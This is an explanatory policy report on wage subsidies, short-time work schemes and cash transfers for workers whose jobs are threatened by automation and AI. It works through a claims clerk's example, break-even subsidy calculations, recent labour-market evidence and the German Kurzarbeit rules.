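# Wage subsidies and cash transfers for workers affected by automation

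## What can governments pay for when automation threatens jobs?

Governments can use wage subsidies and cash transfers to support people who lose work, or may lose it, to machines and software. A wage subsidy lowers the cost of employing someone or raises what a worker earns from a job. A cash transfer goes to a person rather than an employer, and the person doesn't need a job to get it. Governments spent heavily on both during the COVID-19 pandemic, when most people expected the threat to jobs to be temporary. Both are under discussion again now that language models have begun to do office tasks, and this threat to jobs may be permanent.

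The British economist Arthur Cecil Pigou made an early case for wage subsidies in *The Theory of Unemployment* (1933). Employers will not hire someone whose work is worth less to them than it costs, so subsidizing that cost should make them want to hire more people. Pigou was concerned only with unemployment. The American economist Edmund Phelps took up the idea in the 1990s to address low-skilled workers' pay as well, and proposed limiting the subsidy to employees of qualifying firms.

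### Temporary and persistent shocks

An automation shock is a fall in employers' demand for some kind of human work because a machine or program can now do it more cheaply or better. New technology does not always produce one. An insurer that can process claims at half the old cost may cut its prices, win customers and need as many clerks as before. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) note that employment in an occupation can rise or fall when its workers become more productive, depending partly on how strongly customers respond.

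Where demand for the work does fall, the fall can be temporary or persistent. A hotel that empties in a pandemic fills again, and a receptionist who stayed on the payroll can return to work immediately, but demand for typing pools never recovered. In a temporary shock, public money that keeps workers with their employers spares the employers from hiring again and the workers from looking for new jobs. In a persistent shock, the same money keeps workers in jobs with no future, unless they use the time to prepare for other work.

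The distinction concerns the work rather than the person. Demand for claims clerks may never recover, even if a particular clerk finds another job within three months. It is also hard to tell at the time whether a shock will last. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models and so is an interested party, builds its *Economic Policy Framework* around this uncertainty. The company wants temporary support if the labour market settles after a shock, and more permanent measures if the fall in demand for human labour lasts. It adds that some measures suited to a passing shock could do harm in a lasting one, because they tie income more tightly to employment when that tie may need to loosen.

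### One clerk, seven kinds of payment

Suppose a clerk at an insurance company earns $1,000 for a 40-hour week processing claims, and her employer has just bought software that handles the routine cases. The amounts in this example are invented, and real schemes vary a good deal.

A government can pay a company to keep a worker whose job is threatened by automation, through a wage subsidy called a retention subsidy. The company might receive $200 for each week she stays on the payroll, until the scheme ends. Anthropic lists a version meant for automation, a multi-year tax credit for companies that keep their staff and move them into substantially different roles as they adopt AI.

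Short-time work is a retention scheme in which employers cut workers' hours and the state replaces part of the lost pay. If the software removes two-fifths of her work, the company can cut her week to 24 hours and pay her $600, which is $400 less than before. The share of lost pay that a benefit makes up is its replacement rate. At a rate of 60 per cent, she gets $240 from the state, receives a total of $840 before tax, and keeps her contract. The employer normally has to show that it lacks work for her, and the support ends when her hours recover or the scheme reaches its time limit.

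Now suppose the company lets her go. Unemployment insurance pays her directly, as long as she worked enough beforehand to qualify and, in most systems, keeps looking for a job. If it replaces half her old wage, she gets $500 a week until she finds work or her entitlement runs out, which happens after 26 weeks in most American states. A federal programme extends that period in states with high unemployment, though Anthropic points out that the extensions can start late and unevenly.

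A hospital billing office is thinking of hiring her at $700 a week, $300 less than she used to earn. A hiring credit pays the new employer for taking on a worker, often from a target group such as the long-term unemployed, and typically covers only the first months or the first year. Wage insurance would pay her part of the gap between her old and new wages, provided that she lost her old job and took a worse-paid one. A scheme that covers half the gap would add $150 a week until its term ends or her pay catches up.

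An in-work tax credit also raises what she takes home, but it depends on low earnings, not on a past layoff. A worker can claim it every year with no time limit, but it shrinks as her pay rises. The main American example, the Earned Income Tax Credit, pays more to parents and comes once a year, after the worker files a tax return. The clerk would earn too much to get it if she made $36,400 a year and had no children.

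Guaranteed income is regular cash without a work requirement. It is called universal basic income when everyone receives it. An insurance clerk who gets $1,000 a month would keep getting it if she lost her job and later went to work at a hospital. The payments stop when the programme ends or, in versions limited to poorer households, when her income passes a ceiling.

### The labour market in late 2026

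The clerk's story assumes a layoff. Most of the recent evidence from the United States concerns people whom nobody hired.

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* with RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. Two dozen large companies and philanthropies back RAISE US, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report the study's main findings. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued on its 2005 to 2019 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the shortfall to reduced hiring, not layoffs. They regard AI as a possible cause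 and also name higher interest rates and the unwinding of the pandemic hiring boom, but comparing employment with its earlier trend cannot show which of these contributed most.

Taking all ages together, Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University found no general loss of jobs in payroll records up to June 2026. They followed a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how far a language model could take over their tasks. Employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed group.

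Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment has fallen by about 11 per cent since 2022 in the two most exposed groups and grown by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups is now 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. The declines are concentrated where people use AI to do tasks outright; employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly as an aid.

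The gap opened through hiring. Separations, including resignations and layoffs, became less common among young workers in both the most and the least exposed occupations, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed. Job advertisements are consistent with this. On the job site Indeed, entry-level postings were 7.5 per cent lower in May 2026 than a year earlier, while senior postings were 14.7 per cent higher, according to *The Capability Transfer* (2026).

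It is much less clear how much of this AI has caused, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive. In their regressions, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The difference falls to 9.1 points when they control for the share of college graduates in each occupation, and to 8.0 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they add interest rates and remote work. AI could still be a cause, because language models may be best at the written-down knowledge that colleges teach, and education would then be part of how AI affects employment. But some of the divergence predates ChatGPT, and the divergence is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample, which over-represents large firms.

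*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) comes closer to a causal answer by studying individual firms that adopted AI programming tools. Those firms hired fewer early-career workers from outside, but did not lose more existing staff or make fewer internal transfers. Its estimates attribute at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022 to a wider contraction in those occupations. The part due to AI may not lower total technical employment, because candidates whom large adopters reject may find work at smaller employers.

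Other researchers find little or no effect. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey to examine June, July and August 2026, the months when new graduates look for their first job. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump relative to earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without a degree. The result held when they added people who want a job but have stopped searching or have not yet started, a group that raises the graduate rate by nearly two percentage points. This conflicts with the payroll evidence less than it seems to, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a warehouse job is missing from the payroll data on jobs exposed to AI but counts as employed in the survey. The survey is also imprecise for so narrow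 a group and could miss a modest effect.

The main rival explanation is remote work, which may make novices harder to train. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a study by Lambert and Schindler of job postings and new hires in four English-speaking countries, which found that remote work explains the fall in entry-level employment better than AI does. The two are hard to separate because the jobs people can do from home are largely the jobs language models can do; the correlation in that study is 0.7. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to their regressions, the gap for young workers shrank only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. However, Fairlie and Wu found some sign that graduate unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that allow remote work.

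International bodies are more sceptical of an AI effect than the payroll researchers. *The Capability Transfer* quotes the OECD as finding that the role of language models in young people's difficulties "appears to be limited", and notes that the European Central Bank attributes the euro area's weakness to the business cycle. The cycle is now a less convincing explanation in the United States, where the economist Guy Berger saw mounting evidence in late September that the year's labour-market recovery had regained momentum (Berger 2026, *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*).

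The cause of the missing jobs is disputed, and it affects how long the losses will last. If high interest rates and the surge in hiring during the pandemic explain them, many of the jobs should come back. If AI explains them, most probably will not, and the same may be true of remote work. The evidence so far supports the view that entry-level hiring has fallen in office jobs exposed to AI, and that AI has likely contributed, though by how much is unknown.

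### Layoffs and missing hires

A company can shrink its claims department without dismissing anyone by not replacing clerks who retire or resign. The remaining clerks keep their jobs, but a graduate who would have been hired loses out and will never know which job it was.

Most of the instruments that would have helped the clerk depend on a job that this graduate never had. A retention subsidy cannot reach her because no employer has her on its payroll. The government would still be paying the insurer to keep clerks whom the company had no plan to dismiss. Economists call this deadweight, meaning subsidy spent on jobs that would have existed without it. Short-time work fails her because she has no hours to cut. Unemployment insurance requires a work record, and wage insurance requires an old wage to compare with the new one.

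A hiring credit could help a person without work if it persuades an employer to hire her, and an in-work tax credit could help if she takes a low-paid job and meets the other conditions. Guaranteed income would reach her whether or not she finds a job. Anthropic also proposes monthly payments for new entrants who still have no work after a period of documented search, but only as part of its plan for unemployment of around 10 per cent. The national unemployment rate is a poor signal of this problem because it excludes people who want a job but are not actively looking. Anthropic partly accepts this and recommends tracking labour force participation as well. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, would rather use the revenue from AI-driven growth to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services than compensate people for not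 having jobs.

Layoffs may still follow, since employers often stop hiring before they start laying people off. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite early signs from California of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed occupations. If layoffs spread, the clerk's job will be at risk too, and a payment to her employer could then save it.

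## How does a subsidy change an employer's choice between a worker and a machine?

An employer gains by replacing a claims clerk with software if the software costs less than she does, after allowing for the value of whatever she does better. A wage subsidy saves her job only if it is at least as large as that gain.

### The break-even subsidy

Suppose the clerk costs the insurer $60,000 a year: $52,000 in wages plus $8,000 in payroll taxes and benefits. Call this cost w. Having AI do her work would cost c a year. She also adds some value that the AI does not, v, perhaps because she spots forged invoices or can calm an angry customer. If the government pays a share s of her cost, the insurer pays the rest, and it does better to keep her as long as

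w(1 − s) ≤ c + v

The lowest subsidy rate that keeps her in the job is therefore

s* = 1 − (c + v)/w

Suppose v, the extra value of the clerk's work over the software's, is $10,000. If the AI costs $40,000, replacing her saves the insurer $60,000 but costs it $50,000 in software and lost value. A subsidy of $10,000, or 17 per cent of her cost, removes the gain. The break-even rate rises to 50 per cent if the AI costs $20,000 and to 67 per cent if it costs $10,000, because each dollar off the AI's cost adds a dollar to the break-even subsidy. If the AI were free, the rate would be 83 per cent, because the clerk's work would still be worth $10,000 more than the software's. But v may also shrink as AI improves, which would raise the rate further.

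For a single job the choice is all or nothing. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) contains a general proof that when the cost ranking of a human and an AI agent reverses, the cheapest arrangement moves all the work they share from one to the other. If it takes a 50 per cent subsidy to keep a clerk employed, a 40 per cent subsidy won't save her job, and a 60 per cent subsidy gives her employer $6,000 a year more than necessary. Governments will struggle to avoid both mistakes because they observe neither c nor v, and the employer has a reason to understate them.

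An employer has a further reason to keep a clerk it may need later. If the insurer expects the fall in work to pass, and hiring and training a replacement would cost $10,000, keeping her is worth $10,000 more this year. With AI at $20,000, the break-even subsidy rate drops from 50 to 33 per cent. If the fall in work persists, the insurer will not need a replacement, so keeping her does not save that $10,000 and the subsidy has to be larger.

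### How fast AI is getting cheaper

Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling vary widely, mainly because researchers measure different things. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026), who work with the research group Epoch AI, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They found that this cost falls thirteenfold each year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did it for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls fastest just after AI first reaches a given score. After two years, the decline slows to a factor of 4.7 a year.

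AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text. Using posted prices across the whole market, Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the price per token at a given quality fell by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly 10 to 59 per cent. It didn't fall in the last seven months. Existing models hardly got cheaper; the decline came from new models that were better and cost about the same. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied a large online marketplace for AI models and put the decline at about 70 per cent a year. This decline also came from new models and not price cuts, so an employer has to keep switching to newer models to get the savings.

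Cheaper tokens do not guarantee cheaper work, because a newer model may use many more of them on the same task. Zhu could not establish whether the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had risen or fallen. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) points out that much of the progress on demanding tests has required more expensive models. Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026) reports that some companies now spend more on AI than on salaries, and quotes an Nvidia vice president who says his team's computing costs are "far beyond the costs of the employees". But his team develops deep learning systems, so its bills are a poor guide to the cost of processing an insurance claim. For such routine work, Roodman and Bye's measure is probably the closest, because the insurer needs a fixed level of ability and can buy the cheapest model that has it.

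But besides the price of the model, c includes the insurer's costs of installing the system, maintaining it, checking its output and satisfying regulators. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) assumes by default a fixed cost of about $3.5 million for implementing and maintaining an AI system over its lifetime, before any spending on data or computing. If such a system lasted five years and replaced 100 clerks, the fixed cost would be $7,000 per clerk per year. If it replaced ten, the fixed cost would be $70,000 per clerk per year, more than a clerk costs. Small firms can avoid much of this expense by buying ready-made products, but where a company needs its own system, large employers will be able to replace people first.

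The mix of costs matters a lot to a government planning a subsidy lasting several years. The table starts with AI costing $40,000 a year and holds w and v constant.

| Yearly change in the cost of AI | Break-even subsidy now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Falls by 40% | 17% | 43% | 59% |
| Falls thirteenfold | 17% | 78% | 83% |
| Half falls thirteenfold, half (setup and human checking) stays the same | 17% | 47% | 50% |

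When people still have to check the AI's work, the cost of using it, c, can't fall below their pay, which limits the subsidy needed to keep a worker competitive. When no one has to check it, c can keep falling, so a subsidy rate that is generous in the first year may not save any jobs in the second.

### How employers and workers share the subsidy

So far we have assumed that the clerk's wage stays the same. But when a subsidy covers many employers, they compete for workers and wages tend to rise, so workers receive some of the subsidy through higher pay. Economists call the split between employers and workers the incidence of the subsidy.

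It depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand, η, is the percentage by which employers expand employment when labour becomes 1 per cent cheaper to them. The elasticity of supply, ε, is the percentage by which people offer more work when pay rises by 1 per cent. Both are written here as positive numbers. Suppose a subsidy of s per cent raises wages by x per cent. Labour then costs employers s − x per cent less, so they want η(s − x) per cent more of it, and workers offer εx per cent more. Wages settle where these are equal, which gives

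workers' share = x/s = η/(η + ε)

Employers keep the rest of the subsidy, and employment rises by s × ηε/(η + ε) per cent. Whichever side responds less to wages, employers or workers, gets more of the subsidy.

Katz (1996), in *Wage Subsidies for the Disadvantaged*, estimated how a 10 per cent wage subsidy would affect low-wage Americans under two sets of assumptions. His best guess was a demand elasticity of 0.5 and a supply elasticity of 0.4, in which case workers receive 56 per cent of the benefit, their wages rise by 5.6 per cent and their employment rises by 2.2 per cent. Studies of the minimum wage suggested that demand might be much less elastic, perhaps 0.1. Workers would then receive only 20 per cent of the benefit, with wages rising by 2 per cent and employment by 0.8 per cent. Katz considered both sets of numbers reasonable.

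If many people are looking for work at the going wage, employers can hire without raising pay, and a 10 per cent subsidy with a labour demand elasticity of 0.5 increases employment by 5 per cent. At the other extreme, a subsidy may create no jobs. *Subsidizing Extra Jobs* (Knabe and Schöb, 2007) models an economy where unions set wages and unemployment benefits are a constant share of pay. In this model, a subsidy on all employment first makes employers want more workers. As jobs become easier to find, unions push wages up until the increase absorbs the entire subsidy. Knabe and Schöb chose these assumptions as the hardest case for wage subsidies, and most evidence suggests at least some gain in employment.

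AI can limit what employers will pay for a worker. If it can do the clerk's whole job for $20,000 a year and her work is worth $10,000 more than the AI's, no insurer will spend more than $30,000 a year on her without a subsidy. She could in principle keep her job by accepting a pay cut that brought her total cost down to that level. A 50 per cent subsidy would spare her the cut, and she would receive all of the benefit. In practice, minimum wages and employment contracts often rule out such a cut, and she may have a better offer elsewhere. If her pay cannot fall and she would otherwise be dismissed, the subsidy preserves her job.

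### Paying for jobs that were safe anyway

Few subsidies go only to workers whose jobs are at risk, and deadweight can easily be the largest part of the bill.

Take a company with 1,000 workers who cost $50,000 each. New software allows it to cut 100 of them. The government offers to pay 20 per cent of everyone's cost, or $10,000 per worker. For 40 of the 100, the gain from replacing them is smaller than $10,000, and the company keeps them. The other 60 still lose their jobs. The government now pays $10,000 for each of the 940 people who remain, a total of $9.4 million, and has saved 40 jobs for a year:

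940 × $10,000 ÷ 40 = $235,000 per job

The subsidy costs the government $235,000 for each job saved, nearly five times what each job costs the employer. About 96 per cent of the money, $9 million, goes to supporting 900 workers whose jobs were never at risk. Even if the subsidy had saved all 100 jobs that were at risk, each would have cost $100,000. The government would recover a little through lower spending on unemployment benefits. If each of the 40 workers whose jobs were saved would otherwise have drawn half their pay for 26 weeks, the government saves $12,500 per person, and the net cost per job falls to $222,500.

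The $9 million of deadweight is a transfer to the company's owners or, if wages rise, its workers. It creates very little employment, yet taxpayers have to fund the full amount.

Short-time work avoids much of this, because it pays only for lost hours. Suppose the company gives every worker a tenth less work, which removes as many hours as dismissing 100 full-time employees. The government replaces 60 per cent of the pay for those hours:

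100 × $50,000 × 60% = $3 million

The company's wage bill falls by $5 million, the same amount the layoffs would have saved, so it doesn't need to dismiss anyone. If the scheme saves all 100 jobs, each job saved costs $30,000. If we treat the $50,000 as pay, each worker loses $5,000 for the hours not worked and gets $3,000 back.

The general subsidy saved fewer jobs because the company still had to pay $40,000 a year for each worker it did not need. Under the hours-based scheme, the company pays nothing for the hours it doesn't use. It also has to cut working hours to claim, which discourages busy companies from applying. Some deadweight remains, since a company might have kept part of the staff anyway or let the numbers fall through retirement. If half the 100 jobs would have survived without the scheme, each job saved costs $60,000. The scheme would cost more per job saved than the general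 subsidy only if it saved fewer than 13 jobs.

It also pays people for not working. Linden, O'Donoghue and Sologon note in *The Structure and Incentives of a COVID related Emergency Wage Subsidy* (2021) that a wage subsidy that covers pay whether or not people are busy gives firms a stronger reason to resume production. That is valuable if customers are about to return, but if software has permanently taken over the work, the $3 million cost recurs every year.

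Governments can also reduce deadweight by, for example, capping the subsidy for high earners or limiting it to firms whose sales have dropped. Ireland's pandemic wage subsidy required a 25 per cent fall in turnover, later raised to 30 per cent. That test would fail for automation because an insurer that replaces its clerks with cheaper software may well see its sales grow.

Estimates of deadweight in real programmes ranged from close to zero to 79 per cent and were higher for broadly targeted schemes. These figures come from a 2005 OECD review of studies of employers' use of wage subsidies, cited by New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (MSD). Differences in deadweight account for much of the variation in measured costs per job.

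### Paying only for additional jobs

A general subsidy covers all employment. If almost all the money goes to jobs that were safe, a government could try a marginal subsidy instead, which covers only employment above some baseline. In the 1,000-worker company, a $10,000 payment for each job above 900 would save the same 40 jobs for $400,000, or $10,000 each.

The baseline is hard to choose because it should equal the number of people the company would have employed without the subsidy, which nobody outside the company knows. If the baseline is 850, the government pays for 90 jobs to save 40, at $22,500 per job saved. If it is 950, the subsidy saves no jobs, because the company would have to keep 50 unneeded workers at full cost before it received any money. Managers could also exaggerate how many jobs they would cut. Katz warns that when governments subsidise struggling firms to prevent layoffs,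 firms may threaten layoffs to get the money.

Most actual schemes have avoided the problem by using past employment as the baseline. The New Jobs Tax Credit, which the United States offered from mid-1977 to the end of 1978, paid half of the first $4,200 of wages per employee for growth of more than 2 per cent over the previous year. No firm could claim more than $100,000, enough for about 47 workers. A large firm that was already growing fast would reach that limit anyway, so the credit gave it no reason to hire one more person. It also gave shrinking firms no reason to keep workers, since a company going from 1,000 workers to 900 would get nothing for stopping at 940.

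A survey that Katz describes found that employment grew over 3 per cent more at firms that knew about the credit than at similar firms that did not. This probably overstates the credit's effect, because firms that were already expanding had the most reason to learn about it. A marginal subsidy like this is better suited to encouraging new jobs than to protecting existing ones.

Marginal subsidies can also limit the share of the money that goes to higher wages. In the model by Knabe and Schöb, a firm whose union demands too much can give up the subsidy, lay off workers and sell less at a higher price. The union knows this and asks for less, so employment rises, whereas a general subsidy would have had no effect on it. This result depends on the government not penalizing firms that shrink. If it fined them for every job they cut, shrinking would cost them more, and unions could again turn the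 whole subsidy into pay.

New firms create a loophole in a marginal subsidy. Every job in a new company counts as additional, so an existing employer could move its business into a new company and claim for its entire staff, as it could under a general subsidy. Excluding new firms closes the loophole but denies help to businesses that may be creating the jobs displaced workers need.

### Displacing workers without a subsidy

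Subsidising one worker's job can also cause another worker to lose theirs. An insurer that uses a subsidy to keep its clerks and lower its premiums may take customers from an unsubsidised rival, which may then dismiss some of its clerks. Suppose 15 of the 40 jobs saved in the earlier example were offset by job losses at rivals. Total employment would be only 25 higher, and the general subsidy would have cost $376,000 for each additional job. Opening the scheme to every insurer reduces this problem but increases deadweight.

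Within a company, when a subsidy makes one person cheaper than another with similar skills, the employer may choose the cheaper one and employ no more people than before. Estimates of this substitution ranged from 21 to 63 per cent in the review that MSD cites. A subsidy restricted to existing staff would put a new graduate at a disadvantage, because the insurer would receive it for keeping an experienced clerk but pay the full cost of hiring the graduate.

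Hiring subsidies for people with poor job prospects seem to have less of this problem. IZA World of Labor's *Can hiring subsidies benefit the unemployed?* concludes that they have lower deadweight and smaller indirect harms than general wage subsidies, provided the targeting is neither too loose nor too tight. *Displacement effects of the Finnish hiring subsidy* tests this more directly, using a 2015 funding change that unexpectedly led some Finnish regions to suspend new grants while others continued. Over the following year, subsidised wages among people with low employment prospects fell by €37.2 million relative to regions that still offered grants, and total wages in the same group fell by €32.7 million.

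If employers would have hired the same people anyway, or had been passing over others in the group to hire them, unsubsidised wages should have risen to fill most of the gap, but they filled only about 12 per cent of it. These figures don't measure losses among people outside the group. They also come from a subsidy for hiring, whereas a subsidy that protects experienced office staff is most likely to hurt new entrants, and a count of the jobs saved would not include them.

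## How does short-time work operate?

Short-time work benefits cover only lost hours, so officials have to verify the loss. They also have to check that the employer couldn't avoid it and that the work is likely to return. Germany has paid the benefit since 1910, when potash mining slumped. Its scheme, Kurzarbeit, is the one other countries copy most often.

### A German claim from notice to audit

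Suppose a German maker of pump parts employs 90 people, and its largest customer suspends orders for about half a year. The managers want to cut the hours of 36 machinists by 40 per cent. The federal employment agency, the Bundesagentur für Arbeit, pays the short-time work benefit and sets out the conditions in its guide for employers, *Merkblatt Kurzarbeitergeld (Merkblatt 8a)* (2026).

Managers first need the right to shorten the working week. If the staff have a works council, an elected body that represents them, managers must reach a written agreement with it. If there is no council, they can shorten the week only as the collective agreement or individual contracts allow. A works council also comments on the company's application and can file the first notice itself.

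That notice has to reach the agency in writing or online, not by phone. The agency pays for no month before the one in which the notice arrives, so a company that cuts hours in March and files in April gets nothing for March. Managers have to explain why work is short, give figures showing how far the plant is below capacity, name the main customers and say why they expect the work to return.

The lost hours must have an economic cause, such as a lack of orders or materials, or result from an unavoidable event, such as a flood or a pandemic closure. Dips that are normal for the season or the industry don't qualify. The loss must also be temporary, with a return to full hours reasonably likely in the foreseeable future, for as long as the company claims. If managers decide during that time to close the plant, they must tell the agency immediately, and the payments normally end.

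The agency lists automation as a possible economic cause if the company is reorganising in response to wider economic developments. A plant that is half idle for three months while engineers install robots might therefore qualify if its staff then return to full hours. An insurer that has permanently replaced its clerks' work with software would not qualify. Germany has a separate benefit for permanent losses of work.

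Before claiming, the company must also try to avoid the loss. Staff have to take leftover holiday before it expires and use up most of the hours they have saved in working-time accounts. Where it makes business sense, managers should produce for stock, bring forward maintenance or move people to busier departments. The company must keep looking for such options while it receives the benefit.

Finally, at least a third of the workforce must lose more than 10 per cent of their gross pay in the month. For the pump maker that means 30 people, and it qualifies because 36 lose that much. Colleagues with smaller losses can then receive the benefit too.

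Workers qualify only if their jobs are covered by social insurance, which excludes the small part-time jobs known as mini-jobs. They lose the benefit if the company gives them notice, so employers can't use it to pay people they are dismissing. The agency can also offer workers another job while they are on short hours, and may suspend their benefit for up to 12 weeks if they turn down a suitable one without good reason.

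According to *Short-Time Work Extensions* (Brinkmann, Jäger and colleagues, 2025), companies in the scheme decide each month how far to cut each employee's hours. They pay the benefit with the wages and claim it back from the agency. They must file within three months of the end of each month, and the agency rejects late claims whatever the reason. The health insurer TK (2026) points out to employers that they have to finance the benefit in advance, which can be difficult for a company already short of cash.

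The law normally limits the benefit to 12 months. A government regulation, *Vierte Verordnung über die Bezugsdauer für das Kurzarbeitergeld* (2025), raises the limit to 24 months until 31 December 2026. Unless the government renews it, the limit then returns to 12 months. A company that started in January 2025 can therefore claim for 24 months without a break, one that started in July 2025 for 18, and one that started in January 2026 for 12. When an earlier regulation made the same change in January 2025, Regensburger Nachrichten reported that companies wanting more time had to file again and explain why the loss of work was still temporary. A company can also start a new benefit period after three months without the benefit, if it meets all the conditions again.

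Every payment is provisional. After the last one, the agency asks for selected payroll and working-time records and makes a final decision. If records are missing, the company bears the consequences. It must repay money it obtained through intentional or grossly negligent false statements, and it risks a fine of up to €5,000. Paying before auditing gets money to companies quickly, but the agency may have to recover overpayments from companies that have since gone bankrupt.

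### One machinist's pay

The agency replaces 60 per cent of lost net pay, or 67 per cent for a worker with a child. It calculates net pay by a standard formula, deducting a flat 20 per cent for social insurance and then income tax. The table shows a machinist who normally earns €3,000 a month before tax and is in the tax class for single people. The benefits come from the agency's *Tabelle zur Berechnung des Kurzarbeitergeldes (Kug)* (2026), and the net wages are calculated from them.

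| Monthly amount | Full hours | 40% cut, no child | 40% cut, with a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross wage | €3,000 | €1,800 | €1,800 |
| Net wage | €2,102 | €1,385 | €1,385 |
| Benefit | none | €430 | €480 |
| Total take-home pay | €2,102 | €1,815 | €1,865 |
| Loss of take-home pay | none | 14% | 11% |

Her take-home pay falls by 14 per cent when she works 40 per cent less. Income tax reduces the loss because it takes a smaller share of a lower wage. Her actual pay will differ slightly from the standardised figures. The benefit is tax-free but raises the tax rate on her other income, so she may owe tax at the end of the year.

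German employers must pay health, long-term care and pension contributions, including the worker's half, on 80 per cent of the lost gross pay, a cost the earlier example left out. The machinist loses €1,200 of gross pay, so the company owes contributions on €960. At the current combined rate of about 40 per cent, this comes to €384 a month.

### Why busy companies rarely claim

A company can claim only for hours that its staff don't work, so it has to give up whatever they would have produced. Let y be the value of an hour's output after the cost of materials, w the normal cost of the hour to the employer, and f what the employer still pays if nobody works it. Cutting the hour saves w − f and loses y. The company gains only if

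y < w − f

An hour of the machinist's work costs the company about €21, including the usual social contributions. If the company cuts that hour, it still owes about €5.50 in contributions, so it saves about €15.50 and gains only if the hour would have produced less than that. In a busy plant the hour might produce €35, and the company would lose money by claiming short-time work support. It would accept a general subsidy of €5 an hour, because it could collect that without giving up any output.

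This screens out busy companies without the agency having to know what an hour of work is worth to them. But a company can report hours as lost while its staff keep working, and so get both the benefit and the output. The agency therefore inspects working-time records, which are much easier to check for a factory shift than for a clerk working at home.

Paying only for lost hours excludes companies with plenty of work, but highly profitable companies can still qualify if they have too little work for their staff. If software handles an insurer's routine claims, an extra hour from a clerk may be worth very little even when the insurer has record sales. The insurer would gain by applying for the subsidy, so the scheme has to rely on the requirement that the loss of work is temporary to exclude it.

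### Easy approval in Italy, little use in the United States

Italy's extraordinary scheme, the Cassa Integrazione Guadagni Straordinaria, was far easier for employers to use. Giupponi and Landais (2022), in *Subsidizing Labor Hoarding in Recessions*, describe how it worked around the financial crisis of 2008. Eligible companies, generally those with more than 15 employees, could claim because of weak demand, a need to restructure or even insolvency. They had to justify the request and submit a recovery plan, but the labour ministry approved 99.99 per cent of applications. Some companies may not have applied because they expected to be refused, but the grounds were so broad that there can't have been many.

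Italy's scheme replaced about 80 per cent of lost pay up to a cap, which was €1,065 a month in 2009. A worker who earned €2,500 a month and lost all her hours would have received 43 per cent of her pay. Her employer paid a fee of 3 per cent of the subsidy, or 4.5 per cent if it had more than 50 employees, so at most €48 a month for her. Under the current German rules, an employer would pay about €800 a month for the same worker. In 2015 Italy replaced the flat fee with one that rises as an employer uses the scheme more.

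Almost all Italian companies stayed in the scheme for exactly 12 months, the limit for a company in crisis. *Transformation angehen statt Kurzarbeit verlängern* (Fitzenberger, Kagerl and Wolter, 2026) reports that only about 6 per cent of companies in Germany used their full entitlement between 2009 and 2018. The low Italian fee probably explains part of the difference, since employers that paid almost nothing had little reason to leave early. Italy also went through a longer recession.

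In 2020, 27 US states had laws on short-time compensation, the American form of short-time work. Congress had promoted it in 2012 and did so again in 2020. Yet Giupponi and Landais describe its use as almost non-existent at a time when 15 per cent of employees in Germany and 35 per cent in France were on short-time work.

The way American states finance the benefit probably explains much of this. They pay it through unemployment insurance, as a share of the full weekly benefit proportional to the cut in hours. A clerk who would receive $500 a week after a layoff gets $200 if her employer cuts her hours by 40 per cent. Suppose an insurance company has five such clerks and enough work for three. The state pays $1,000 a week whether the company cuts everyone's hours by 40 per cent (five payments of $200) or dismisses two clerks (two payments of $500). States generally recover either cost from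 the employer in the same way, through higher payroll taxes in later years.

So the state's money gives the insurer no reason to prefer shorter hours, and keeping all five clerks usually means paying for five health insurance plans instead of three. The insurer also needs the state to approve a plan for sharing the work, whereas it can usually lay people off without anyone's consent and call them back later. A German employer faces much stricter rules on dismissal. Brinkmann and colleagues note that American politicians also tend to respond to recessions by extending unemployment benefits, while German politicians extend short-time work.

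### What each rule prevents and what it costs

Entry conditions are meant to keep out companies that could manage without help. But checking them takes time, and in a sudden slump an employer may dismiss people before it gets an answer. Germany relaxed its conditions during the pandemic for this reason. Its labour ministry, BMAS, lowered the share of staff who had to be affected from a third to a tenth, so nine people at the pump maker would have been enough. It also opened the scheme to temporary agency workers and no longer expected companies to let staff run up negative balances in their working-time accounts first.

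The one-third rule also encourages employers to spread a loss of work across their staff. If the pump maker had work for only 80 of its 90 staff, it could not claim for ten people with nothing to do, but it could claim if it cut everyone's hours by 11 per cent. The rule suits a general fall in orders better than automation, which often removes the work of one small group. That group might still qualify, because the agency treats a department as a separate establishment if it has its own management and purpose.

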